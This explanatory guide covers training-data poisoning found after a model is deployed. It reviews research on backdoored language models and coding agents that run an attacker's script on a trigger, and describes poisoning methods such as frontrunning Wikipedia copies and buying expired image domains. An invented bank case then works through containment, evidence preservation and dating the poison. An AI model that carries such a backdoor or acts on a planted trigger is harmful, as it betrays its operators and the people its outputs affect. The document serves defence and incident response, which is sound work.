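# Training-data poisoning found after deployment: dating it, auditing past outputs and deciding whether to retrain

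## What data poisoning is and why it is often found late

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of the data from which a machine-learning model learns. An attacker who cannot access the model itself adds or changes some of its training records. The developer then trains the model as usual and deploys it with whatever it learned from those records. In an evasion attack, by contrast, someone disguises a single input to get it past a sound model, and the effect ends with that input. A poisoned model keeps its fault for as long as it is in use. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning training data, stresses this difference. Developers often learn of the fault only after months of service, when they have past decisions to check as well as a model to repair.

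### How altered data changes a model

A model of this kind is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. In a model that judges card payments, for example, each training record holds the details of a past payment (amount, merchant, country and so on) and a label, "fraud" or "legitimate". During training, a program compares the model's prediction for each record with the label, measures the error, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. The goal is to find the parameters θ that minimize the sum of L(f(x; θ), y) over all records, where f(x; θ) is the prediction for payment x, y is the label, and L is the measure of error. The model's rule for identifying fraud therefore comes from fitting the records, not from a person writing it down.

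A poisoned example is a training record that an attacker added or altered to change what the model learns. Each one adds a term to the loss that training minimizes, and one term among millions usually has little effect. Poisoned examples have more influence where clean records are scarce. Suppose a certain value in one field is very rare, and an attacker supplies a few hundred records in which suspicious payments with that value are labeled "legitimate". The clean records contain almost no evidence about the value, so the poisoned examples determine what the model learns about it. The model can fit them by learning an exception, with little change to its other predictions. The share of poisoned records in a dataset is therefore a poor guide to the damage.

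### The main kinds

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts poisoning attacks by what the attacker wants from the finished model. The crudest aim is to make the model perform badly on everything. NIST, the US standards institute, describes an early example in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning (2025). Researchers wrote spam containing long runs of words typical of legitimate mail, and a filter that trained on it began to block legitimate messages.

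Targeted misclassification is a narrower attack, in which the attacker wants the model to get particular inputs wrong without altering those inputs. In an incident on VirusTotal, a service that classifies malware, attackers submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family so that the classifier would mislabel that family. How well such attacks work depends heavily on the target input. Researchers usually report one average success rate, and *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) argues that this hides the variation. An attack with a modest average success rate may still be likely to succeed against an easy target.

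A backdoor is planted behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The standard example is BadNets, from 2017, which added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a chosen class. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class and handled other images normally.

In clean-label poisoning, the poisoned examples have correct labels. An attacker can use it for any of the aims above. It arises naturally where outsiders supply the data and someone else labels it. With malware, for example, anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, and antivirus signatures then provide the label, so the attacker shapes only the file. According to NIST, clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than those with false labels, but *SAGE* notes that they survive inspections that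 would expose a flipped label at once. An investigator who searches only for wrong labels may therefore find nothing and wrongly conclude that the dataset is sound.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

General degradation usually shows up in the figures that developers already watch, such as accuracy and the rate of false alarms, but a backdoor does not, mostly because accuracy is an average over all test inputs. If ten records in a test set of 100,000 carry the trigger and the model gets all ten wrong, accuracy falls by one hundredth of a percentage point, which no one would notice. More often the test set contains no trigger at all. Developers also commonly set aside part of the collected data for testing. If that part includes some of the attacker's records, it also includes the attacker's labels, so the test counts the planted behaviour as correct.

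Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that poisoned models can look normal in ordinary tests. They trained language models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), of which up to 0.1% was poison, and then turned the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run an attacker's script. One trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name, and the other was a rare string of characters. With the file path, the largest model reached an attack success rate (the share of test inputs aimed at the planted behaviour on which the model does what the attacker wanted) of 92.7%. That count is generous, because one success in 32 attempts at the same prompt was enough. With the rare string, the rate was only 10.5%. On general benchmarks,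 the poisoned models of that size averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned one. On a standard set of ordinary command-line requests, the poisoned models produced the attacker's command in 0.0% of samples.

So discovery tends to come from outside the test routine. Someone may notice a strange output or receive a tip-off, or a data supplier may report a breach. A scan of the model may also flag a problem, although Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls this kind of detection inherently challenging, because a backdoored model behaves normally under almost all conditions. How the problem is discovered affects what investigators have to work with. A strange output gives them an input that may contain the trigger, but no date. A supplier's breach notice gives them dates and a set of suspect records, but does not show whether the intruder altered any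 of them or what the alteration was meant to do.

A strange output can also have nothing to do with training. Schneier reports in *Poisoning AI Training Data* that a journalist published an invented ranking of hot-dog-eating reporters on a personal website, and leading chatbots repeated it within 24 hours. A developer would need far longer than that to collect the page and train a new model on it. The chatbots probably found the page through web search while answering, in which case the operator can simply block it.

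### How much poison an attack needs

Until recently, researchers mostly assumed that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data, which for a large language model would mean a huge volume of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents placed at random in each model's training data. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount of text, and repeated every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

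Each poisoned document contained a stretch of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of the output (roughly, how improbable the text is) with and without the trigger, and counted a rise above 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. It worked even on the 13-billion-parameter model, which was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of that model's training tokens.

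The pattern held in smaller experiments with other behaviours. One backdoor switched the model's language from English to German. Another, which the team planted during fine-tuning (a later, shorter round of training on selected examples), made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In the fine-tuning runs, the number of poisoned examples still determined whether the attack succeeded when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

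The figure of 250 documents may not hold for other behaviours or larger models. Gibberish is easy to teach and harmless, and Fortune (2025) relays the researchers' caution that the test behaviour is unlikely to pose significant risks in frontier models. They trained no model above 13 billion parameters from scratch, and did not establish whether the backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw model into a product. Later work by Hu and colleagues gives some idea of how much poison a more dangerous behaviour requires. Their 92.7% figure came from a poison share of 0.1%, which on 100 billion tokens is about 100 million tokens of poison, compared with some 420,000 for the 250 documents. Yet their largest model still showed some success at a share of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens. A weak version of a harmful backdoor may thus need only slightly more poison than the gibberish did,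 and a reliable one much more.

Attackers who control more of the training process can do much more than those who can only slip records into another organisation's data. In November 2026 Microsoft's security researchers published Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues' *Trained to betray* (2026), which deals with poisoned datasets and model files that lead coding agents to run malicious code. Three of them also worked with Northeastern University on Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues' *Kerkoporta* (2026), in which the attacker runs the whole fine-tuning. The attacker trains an openly available model on poisoned examples, repairs the resulting loss of skill with further training, and publishes the model for others to download. When the trigger appears in something the agent reads, the agent issues a harmful command and the surrounding software carries it out. Syros and colleagues report attack success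 rates of up to 96.2%, and some of their poisoned models scored better than the clean version on standard tests, which gives users a reason to adopt them.

### Campaigns and confirmed cases

In 2026 poisoning also became a form of organised protest. A group of industry insiders started Poison Fountain, which asks website operators to insert links that feed bad data to the programs collecting text for AI companies. Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, quoting The Register, traces the idea to the October 2025 paper by Souly and colleagues. According to Red Hot Cyber, participants have given up on regulation and regard sabotage as the only way to halt AI development. A Reddit group devoted to poisoning was created in January and had 46,000 followers by August. That month, AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reported that posts by the group's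 members had briefly caused DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to display the claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. This was probably another case in which the false information came through search rather than training.

State-aligned propaganda presents the same difficulty of proof on a larger scale. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) counted pages from the English-language site of Pravda, a pro-Kremlin network, in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on. The count rose from 37 in November 2024 to roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab could not test whether models had absorbed these pages, because the large open model it used was trained on data ending in December 2023, before most of them existed. It could test an older Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages, but failed to get the model to reproduce any of that material. Finding pages in an archive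 does not prove that they poisoned a model, because developers filter what they collect and bad pages may never reach training.

Few attacks on deployed models have been publicly documented. NIST names three: the VirusTotal incident, mass mailings meant to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, and Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and that Microsoft withdrew in less than a day. INSS (2026), an Israeli security-studies institute, lists four prominent real-world cases in a long memorandum, but two of them look like research demonstrations. The true number could well be higher, since a backdoor that nobody has triggered in public would not be on any list. Banerjee, writing about sabotage in general, also notes that victims are reluctant to publicise a compromise and attackers have no reason to.

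In all three incidents NIST describes, the attackers relied on the system continuing to learn from new data after its release. Many models used in business, including those that screen payments, also learn this way.

### An invented case

In this invented example, a bank uses a model to detect card fraud. On the 1st of each month, the bank retrains the model on the previous 12 months of data. At 1 million records a month, a full training set holds 12 million. One outside supplier provides 8% of these records, or 960,000. The model scores 2 million payments a month. On 30 September 2026, an analyst finds a fraudulent payment that the model had passed as safe. The payment has a rare value in one field.

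At this point the bank has one bad output. It may be an ordinary mistake, since every fraud model misses some fraud, or the rare value may be a trigger. The model in service dates from 1 September and was trained on records from September 2025 to August 2026. The next retraining is due the following morning. Each month's records stay in the training data for a year, so any poisoned examples among them go into 12 successive models before routine retraining drops them.

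If the rare value turns out to be a trigger, the bank has to find out when the poisoned examples entered, which past outputs they changed, and what repair will remove their effect. The date comes first because the size of the audit and the repair depends on it. If the first poisoned examples arrived with the August 2026 data, only the September model learned from them and the bank has 2 million payments to examine. If they arrived in September 2025, every model since 1 October 2025 is suspect and the bank has 24 million payments to examine.

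Past outputs show how far the planted behaviour reaches, and a repair has to cover all of it. A filter that stops payments with the one rare value is quick to install, but it protects the bank only if there is no second trigger. To retrain on records from before the attack, the bank also needs to know when the poisoned data entered. If it can narrow that date only to a span of many months, it must either discard that much recent data or find the poisoned examples one by one.

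## The first steps: confirm, contain and preserve the evidence

The bank has to act before it has proof, because its next retraining starts the following morning and a proper test of the suspected trigger may take days. It begins with steps that take little effort and are easy to undo, such as cancelling that retraining and suspending the deletion of old data. If the rare value turns out to be harmless, the bank has wasted some staff time and kept a slightly old model in service. If the value is a trigger, waiting even a day could put more poisoned examples into a new model and destroy some of the evidence.

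### Telling poisoning from its look-alikes

Brennen (2026) writes in *AI Incident Response Guidebook* that 95% of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 were unintentional. The sample is old and probably misses backdoors that nobody has noticed, but an analyst should still first look for an explanation that doesn't involve an attacker.

Ordinary error is the easiest explanation to check. The analyst takes confirmed frauds that the model catches, changes only the suspect field to the rare value, and runs them through an offline copy of the model. If most of them now pass as safe, the value is probably responsible. If their scores hardly move, the missed payment was probably a fraud that looked legitimate. The analyst should also try other values that are equally rare, because a model may handle any value badly if it has seen few examples of it. A negative result does not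 rule out a trigger, though. NIST describes triggers that change with the rest of the input, and a trigger in payment data could likewise require both a certain value and a certain range of amounts.

Drift means the inputs have changed since training, so the model's rules no longer fit. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, suggests distinguishing drift from an attack by speed. Gradual change points to drift, and abrupt, dramatic change points to an attack. This rule can miss a backdoor, which hardly changes the overall figures. It can also raise false alarms, because one of the agencies' own examples of drift, a data field that switches from miles to kilometres, would happen overnight. The bank can get a better answer by inserting the rare value into old frauds from a period the model handles well. A backdoor will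 work on those too, whereas drift should mainly affect recent payments.

An evasion attack is harder to rule out. A fraudster who sent many small test payments might have found that a clean model scores this value too leniently, and that failure would repeat just as one caused by a backdoor does. To tell the two apart, the bank has to change the training data. It trains one model without the suspect records and a control model without the same number of randomly chosen records. It then repeats both runs with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements of training, such as the order of the records).

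If the failure disappears only when the suspect records are left out, those records caused it. If it also disappears in the control runs, it was fragile, and ordinary error or evasion is more likely. If it survives every run, the cause may be a weakness that any model trained on such data would share, or poison in records nobody has suspected yet. The bank also has to decide which records count as suspect. Leaving out all 960,000 from the supplier is more likely to remove any poisoned records, but does not show which ones caused the failure. Leaving out only the records with the rare value is more precise, but misses any poisoned examples that lack it.

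In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021) built a faster test on similar logic. They divide the training data into two clusters according to how the records affect the model's parameters. They then "unlearn" each cluster in turn, adjusting the trained model to remove those records' influence without retraining it from scratch. If poisoning caused the bad output, that output should persist when they remove a cluster that contains no poison. An evasion attack or an ordinary error depends on the model as a whole, so removing either cluster should change the result.

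Shan and colleagues tried the test on 100 inputs for each pairing of four evasion methods with five datasets, and on 100 ordinary errors per dataset. The test classified none of them as poisoning, but the datasets held images and malware, and the trial did not include drift or labelling mistakes. The researchers also warn of "false flag" attacks, in which someone crafts an input so that the test result implicates an innocent data provider. They want a person to confirm the finding before anyone acts against a provider.

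Honest labelling mistakes are the hardest to distinguish from an attack, because they can teach a model the same thing. Suppose a software update at the supplier started marking every payment with the rare value as "legitimate". The model would learn an exception for that value, and the exception would disappear when the bank removed the records. NIST cites a proof that, without further assumptions about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data. The bank therefore has to look at where the records came from. A mistake usually has a traceable cause, such as a software release, and affects everything that passed through the faulty step. An attack is more likely if the records come from a few new accounts, or if fraudsters began using the value soon after the records arrived.

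The bank can contain the damage before it knows whether the exception was planted, since a fraudster can exploit an accidental one just as easily. Intent matters more later, when the bank decides how hard to look for a second trigger and what to tell the supplier.

### Containing the damage

The right containment measure depends on how well the operator knows the trigger and how much harm a wrong output can do. Blocking every input that contains the trigger is quickest, and it suits a trigger that is exact, easy to recognise and very rare in honest use. However, a block would not stop any second trigger, and it would make the bank refuse honest customers whose payments happen to contain the value.

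Instead, the bank sends payments with the rare value to manual review. This works when such cases are few and reviewers can judge them from other information. Reviewers should not see the model's score, because the attacker may have corrupted it. Their decisions also give the investigators a set of checked cases, which blocking the payments would not.

When nobody knows the trigger, returning to an earlier model may remove planted behaviour that no filter could recognise. Amazon Web Services' *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats* advises being ready to revert to a "known good model version", but does not explain how to establish that a version is good. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft, warns that a fault found in one model may also exist in previous models, and that it may then be hard to build a replacement without the fault.

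The bank's August model, for example, is clean only if all the poisoned examples arrived with the August 2026 records. The latest model trained only on data from before September 2025 is the one dated 1 September 2025, and even that is clean only if the attack began in that month or later. It is also more than a year old and would miss newer kinds of fraud. The bank can run the rare-value test on any old model before restoring it. The test can rule a model out but can't show that it is clean, because it checks only for the trigger the bank already suspects.

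Switching the model off makes sense if wrong outputs could cause serious harm and the operator can neither recognise the trigger nor find a trustworthy earlier version. The operator also needs a fallback. The bank scores about 67,000 payments a day, far too many to check by hand, so it would have to use simple fixed rules, which might let through more fraud than the backdoor does. Since the bank has found only one suspicious payment and can recognise the trigger value, switching the model off would be excessive.

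The decision to take a model offline can stall if nobody knows who may make it. The Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards body OASIS Open, includes a sample division of duties in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). The incident commander is accountable for taking the model offline, engineers carry it out, and legal staff advise.

The bank also cuts the supplier's feed as a precaution, without assuming the supplier is at fault, since it may itself be a victim. This stops new records from arriving, but the 960,000 already in the training set remain. The bank notes the exact time of the cut to work out later how long poison could have been entering. It should also check whether any of its other models were trained on data from the same supplier.

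### Why automatic retraining must stop

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, describes poisoned training data as a way for attackers to keep their foothold through restarts, changed passwords and other interruptions. Automatic retraining makes this possible. If the bank restored a clean model on 30 September and left the retraining schedule running, the program would train a new model on the poisoned records the next morning and deploy it with the backdoor.

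A new training round could even strengthen the backdoor. It would add the September records, which may contain more poison, as well as frauds that the backdoor let through. If the cardholders have not yet complained, those frauds may be labelled "legitimate", and the model would be trained to repeat its mistakes.

The NSA and its partners advise operators to abort a training run if the database fails a check of its digital certificate. That check detects tampering after someone has signed the data. Records that an attacker poisoned before the supplier signed them would pass, so the bank cannot rely on the check to stop the run, and a person has to cancel it. The agencies also recommend regular retraining to keep up with drift, so the harm from a pause grows with each month that the bank goes without a new model.

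### What to freeze

The investigation depends on records that most companies keep for other purposes and delete on a schedule. A snapshot is a dated copy of the training data, stored with a way to check its integrity. A checkpoint is a copy of a model's parameters saved during training or from an earlier release. The bank needs both, along with the records that link each checkpoint to its snapshots.

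| What to keep | What investigators use it for | How routine work destroys it |
|---|---|---|
| Data snapshots | Finding the poisoned examples and seeing when they appeared | The oldest month drops out, or corrections overwrite records in place |
| Checkpoints | Testing which models show the planted behaviour | The release system keeps only the last few versions |
| Training code, settings and random seeds | Rebuilding a model so that any difference comes from the data and not from chance | Engineers update the code, or shut down the machine that held the settings |
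| Access logs | Seeing who added or changed data | Log software deletes entries after a fixed number of days |
| Input and output logs | Finding past payments that contained the trigger and what the model decided | The system stores the decision but discards the full input or the model version |

The bank's retraining of 1 October would use records from October 2025 to September 2026, so the September 2025 records would leave the training set. If the bank deletes records once they leave, it would lose the oldest month of training data for the model now in service. That month might contain the first poisoned examples, or it might show that the attack started later. The bank must suspend deletion separately, because a clean-up program may keep running after someone cancels the training job.

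The Coalition for Secure AI advises responders to make forensic copies before containment, including copies of the model's weights (its parameters), and to keep a chain of custody (a record of everyone who has handled each copy). Copying first matters for any step that replaces something, since restoring an old model may overwrite the current one. Steps that leave the stored records alone shouldn't wait, so the bank can start routing payments to reviewers while the copying is under way.

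For each copy, the bank computes a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A hash made on 30 September can show only that nobody has changed the copy since that day. If the bank also recorded hashes when the data first arrived, it can show that it still holds exactly what the supplier sent. Neither hash shows that the supplier's records were genuine.

A fraud model normally gives the same score to the same payment, so the bank can recompute a missing score if it has kept the full input and the right checkpoint. Language models often give different answers to the same request, so the Coalition for Secure AI calls it essential to save their raw outputs, and to track which user inputs later become training data. It acknowledges that storage is limited and recommends that developers decide what to keep when they design the system. Laws on how long a company must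 or may keep such logs also limit the choice.

The bank can preserve suspect records and still keep them out of training by moving them to a separate store that no training program can read. This departs from some standard security advice. The NSA and its partners write that "suspicious data should not be stored", and that anyone downloading a dataset should discard items that fail a hash check. That advice is sound for keeping bad data out of a training set, but a team that follows it after an attack will delete its best evidence.

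### What the official and industry guidance covers

None of the main guides covers the whole process from a suspicious output to a repaired model. NIST's 2025 taxonomy explains the attacks in detail and lists possible defences, most of them designed for image classifiers. It recommends tracing an attack to its source in the training data, but gives no order of work. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft successor that focuses on AI agents and is open for comment until 18 December. The May 2025 guidance concentrates on prevention through signed datasets, records of where data came from, and checks before training. It notes that one of its remedies, diluting the poison with more clean data, does not work on a model that has already finished training.

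*ATLAS* has a similar emphasis. PromptRiskDB, an unofficial copy of the catalogue, lists measures against poisoned training data that include an inventory of a system's components, limits on publishing datasets, and records of data origin, all of which have to be in place before the attack. Its *Sanitize Training Data* entry also advises removing poisoned data before training, and repeatedly for models that keep learning. The bank could follow this advice only once it knows which records to remove.

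The Coalition for Secure AI comes closest to providing a procedure. Its general advice covers containment, removal of poisoned data, a return to secure model versions, and testing before the system goes back into use. It also provides sample playbooks, which are step-by-step instructions that software can partly carry out. It says a playbook should include containment, recovery and communication, but its playbook for poisoned training data only scans the dataset for anomalies and has a person review the scores. The playbook for attacks on an agent's stored memory does include quarantine and repair. The response plan formally covers only language models and systems built around them, so a bank with a conventional fraud model would have to adapt it.

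People in the field recognise the gap. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the more than 20 leaders and experts consulted ranked incident-response frameworks and playbooks third among the most cost-effective ways to improve AI security. At a NIST workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, named data poisoning as a type of attack on AI and asked whether existing guidance was sufficient. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, asked which example incidents would justify changing NIST's general guide to incident response. Such examples are hard to find for poisoning because so few victims have published anything. According to NIST's bulletin of 2 November, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), both the revision of that guide and the work on evidence collection are still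 to come.

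## Dating the poisoning from records and saved models

Once the bank has frozen its data, models and logs, it can start to work out when the poisoned examples arrived. Its data-handling records set the earliest and latest possible dates. For example, nothing can have come in through the supplier's feed after the bank cut it. Tests on the saved models identify the month in which the planted behaviour became strong enough to measure. That month can fall well after the attack began, because a model may need many poisoned examples before it learns anything from them. An investigator who dates the attack from the first misbehaving model may therefore revert to data that is already poisoned.

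In *Physics-Aware Machine Unlearning for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Haider, Nadeem and Rahman (2026) poisoned 50 rounds of training, starting at round 900, for models that control car chargers and solar inverters. As an ideal repair, they restored the checkpoint from just before round 900 and repeated the 50 rounds on clean data. This repair depends on knowing when the poisoning started, which they knew because they had run the attack themselves. A team that dated the start ten rounds too late would have restored a model that had already learned from the poison.

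### The dates attached to one record

A training record has at least four dates, and an attacker can falsify some of them much more easily than others.

| Date | What it means for a card payment | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | When the customer made the payment | Anyone who can write the record, including an intruder at the supplier |
| Alteration | When someone last changed a field or the label | Anyone with administrator rights over the storage |
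| Collection | When the bank received the record | Someone who can change the bank's intake log |
| First use | When a training run first read the record | Someone who can change the bank's training logs |

These dates can be months apart. Suppose a payment dated 3 February reaches the bank on 10 April, and someone changes its label on 20 April. The model trained on 1 May is the first that can learn from the false label. An investigator who sorted the records by payment date would date the poisoning to 3 February, more than two months too early.

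The collection date is usually the most useful of these for dating an attack. It is close to what Wang and Feizi (2023) call the birth date in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, which is the time a record first became available for collection. They assume that attackers cannot set this date directly. For example, someone may get a false headline onto a news site, but the site dates it. Attackers can still choose when to submit a record, and they can block a clean record and insert it again later so that it looks newer than it is. Where data arrive continuously, Wang and Feizi allow the collector to use the time it first saw each record. That is the safest choice after an attack, provided the intruder could not access the collector's log.

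Wang and Feizi also define two measures of an attack's timing. If t_first and t_last are the birth dates of the earliest and latest poisoned examples, and t_end is the end of data collection, then

earliness = t_end − t_first + 1

duration = t_last − t_first + 1

The bank's September model used data up to August. If poisoned examples had arrived from April to June, the attack would have an earliness of five months and a duration of three. The bank can use the earliness to work out how far back it must go to find data from before the attack. Both measures depend on the first poisoned example, which investigators may never find. The inner window, from the earliest to the latest example they have found, may therefore be shorter than the attack's duration but never longer.

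The definition also covers clean records that the attacker removed. A missing record has no date to inspect, so the bank can detect a removal only by comparing the records it holds with an independent count, such as the supplier's delivery notes.

### Building the outer window

The outer window starts at the last verified clean state of the data and ends when the entry point closes. To find the start, the bank recomputes the cryptographic hash of each monthly snapshot and compares it with the hash it recorded when it made the snapshot. The recorded hashes must have been stored where the attacker could not change them. Otherwise the attacker could have altered a snapshot and replaced its hash to match.

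The bank's last matching snapshot is from 1 March 2026. All the later ones fail the check, but routine corrections could also cause this. When a cardholder reports a fraud, the bank may correct the label in the stored record, and one such correction changes the hash of the whole file. So the bank can verify its snapshots only up to 1 March, and the attack may have begun later.

The hash cannot rule out that the supplier was already sending poisoned records in February, so the bank also has to check the records' contents. It can compare the labels on the supplier's records that contain the rare value with an independent source, such as cardholders' fraud reports. In the invented case, the bank finds nothing wrong and accepts 1 March as its last verified clean state. The check covers only the suspected trigger, so poison for another trigger could be older. Without such a check, the outer window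 would have to start at the oldest supplier record in the training data.

Because the 1 March snapshot holds the original versions of all records from March 2025 to February 2026, the bank can also compare each record with the copy it used later. *FALC* (2026), a paper on AI forensics, treats malicious changes made after a dataset was acquired as a distinct kind of case, in which the investigator asks what the data looked like before and after, and which operations changed it. The bank can check each difference against its log of legitimate corrections and examine any that the log doesn't explain.

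Access logs help establish which routes were open. If they are complete and only the bank's import program wrote to the training data after 1 March, tampering inside the bank is unlikely. The logs cannot rule out poisoning through the supplier's feed, because the import program handles a poisoned delivery just like any other. A week with no log entries does not prove that nothing happened, since an intruder with administrator rights may have deleted them. The bank should compare its logs with any copy kept on a separate system.

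Next, the bank asks the supplier what changed and when, including new subcontractors, software releases, accounts that began submitting records, and known intrusions. These dates are good leads, but the bank shouldn't shorten the window based on them alone, because a supplier that discovered a breach in June may not know that it began in February.

The window closes on 30 September, when the bank cut the feed. The bank should confirm that no second connection stayed open and that no queued files arrived afterwards. If it finds several possible entry points, the outer window runs from the earliest opening to the latest closing.

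The bank's outer window is thus seven months long. The supplier sent about 80,000 records a month, or 560,000 over the window. The bank never trained a model on the last 80,000 because it cancelled the 1 October retraining. The September model's training data therefore contains 480,000 suspect records, half of the supplier's 960,000, assuming nobody altered the older ones in place. Six models, from April to September, could have been trained on poisoned records that arrived in the window.

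### Web data that changes after collection

Developers who train on web pages have a harder time finding a clean starting point, because the same address can return different content on different days. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two attacks that exploit this.

Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because distributing the images would raise problems of cost, privacy and copyright. Each developer downloads the images separately. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and serve different images to everyone who downloads from then on. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning. They estimated that for $60 an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used lists.

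The publication date of such a list is therefore weak evidence of when a developer's copy became poisoned. Two developers can use the same version of a list and end up with different images. The relevant date is when each developer's own program fetched each file. One date for the whole download may be too coarse, because some of the downloads that Carlini and colleagues observed took a few hours and others took several weeks.

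Images downloaded on the day a dataset is released may already be poisoned. COYO-700M came out on 30 August 2022, and that same day Carlini and colleagues found that 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 to buy. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the image addresses, and some domains had expired during that time. The outer window of possible poisoning dates for an image on such a list must therefore start when the makers first visited its page.

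Domain registrations can narrow that window, because a domain's latest buyer could not have replaced its files before the purchase date. Carlini and colleagues looked for real attacks in two datasets by searching for domains that had changed owners and served images different from the originals. They found no malicious case, and the closest match was a domain reseller showing advertisements. This method would miss an attacker who broke into a site without buying its domain.

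The second attack, frontrunning, targets scheduled copies of sites that anyone can edit. Developers train on official copies of Wikipedia, and copying of the English edition starts on the 1st and 20th of each month. An attacker who edits an article just before it is copied gets false text into the copy, where it stays even if editors revert the live page within minutes, as they often do with vandalism. Carlini and colleagues could predict when most articles would be copied to within about 30 minutes, and estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way. They made no edits, and they expect that blocks and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below that figure.

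Frontrunning is easier to date than split-view poisoning because Wikipedia records the exact time of every edit. Investigators can list the edits that made it into a particular copy before editors reverted them. They need the copy itself, since the live article will look normal. The poisoned text may have been public for only a few minutes, but it can affect any model trained on that copy, even years later.

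After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the datasets began to include a hash of each image, and the most popular download program gained an option to check them. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper still had no hashes. Checking hashes also discards a lot of data. One dataset from 2018 listed 3.3 million images, of which 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Resizing or re-encoding an image changes its hash, so most of the other 1.8 million were probably harmless, and a failed hash check on web data is only weak evidence of an attack.

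One proposed defense for Wikipedia is to hold each copy back and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. A one-day delay would catch an estimated 90% of the edits that editors eventually revert, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay.

### Testing the saved models

The bank can also run the rare-value test on all seven monthly models and count how many of the altered frauds each one passes as safe. The test must use only frauds that every model catches in their original form, or an ordinary weakness in one model would look like a successful attack. The results in the invented case follow.

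| Model released on the 1st of | Newest training data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| March | February | 2% |
| April | March | 3% |
| May | April | 38% |
| June | May | 91% |
| July | June | 97% |
| August | July | 97% |
| September | August | 96% |

The May model is the first with a clear effect, but the poisoned examples behind it must have arrived before the bank trained that model on 1 May. A record that came in on 2 April, for example, was not used in training until then. The data therefore contained enough poisoned examples by the end of April to produce a rate of 38%.

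The first poisoned examples may have arrived even earlier. The models that Souly and colleagues trained with only 100 poisoned documents, for example, showed no backdoor. They also found that models of different sizes acquired the backdoor at similar stages of training, after processing a similar number of poisoned documents. The number would be different for the bank, because its model is of another kind and the attacker has another aim, but the same lag can occur. A small batch of poisoned examples could have arrived in March, left the April model at 3%, and taken effect only when more arrived in April.

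The difference between 2% and 3% can't settle this. If the bank used 200 test payments, the difference would be two payments, which could easily be chance. The bank can conclude only that the first poisoned example arrived between 1 March and 30 April. The May result gives a latest possible date for the poison's effect, and the outer window must still start on 1 March.

The bank also can't tell from the rates when the attack ended. The rates stay at 96% or 97% from July onwards, which would happen whether poisoned examples kept arriving until September or the last one came in June. Each model trains on a full year of data, so the earlier examples would still be there. The bank therefore keeps 30 September as the end of the window.

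The bank has only seven models and can test them all. A developer of a large language model may have thousands of checkpoints, and testing each one thoroughly can be expensive. Binary search reduces the number of tests. The developer starts with a range whose first checkpoint is clean and whose last shows the backdoor, then tests the middle checkpoint. If the backdoor is present, the search continues in the earlier half, and otherwise in the later half. Each test halves the range, so a search over N checkpoints takes about log2(N) tests, or roughly 10 for 1,000 checkpoints.

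The result depends on the cut-off the developer uses to separate clean models from backdoored ones. On the bank's seven models, the search would test June (91%), then April (3%), then May (38%). With a cut-off of 50%, May counts as clean and the search returns June, whereas a cut-off of 10% makes it return May. The developer should therefore set the cut-off only a little above the results of clean reference models.

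Binary search also assumes that a backdoor stays once it is present. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor. Three ways of mixing in the poison had all given nearly perfect attack success rates, but the resulting backdoors faded at different speeds. Changing the fine-tuning data can have a larger effect. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted one backdoor in a language model that operates software tools, then fine-tuned the model to add another. Across 115 experiments, the second round of training erased about 56% of the original backdoors.

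If the middle checkpoint comes just after such a round and tests clean, the search discards the earlier half, which contains the true start, and continues in the wrong place. In some of the experiments by Huang and colleagues, the old trigger survived but set off the new backdoor's action, so testing only for the old action would have missed it. Developers can reduce both risks by testing extra checkpoints before and after every change of training data, and by recording any unusual response to the trigger.

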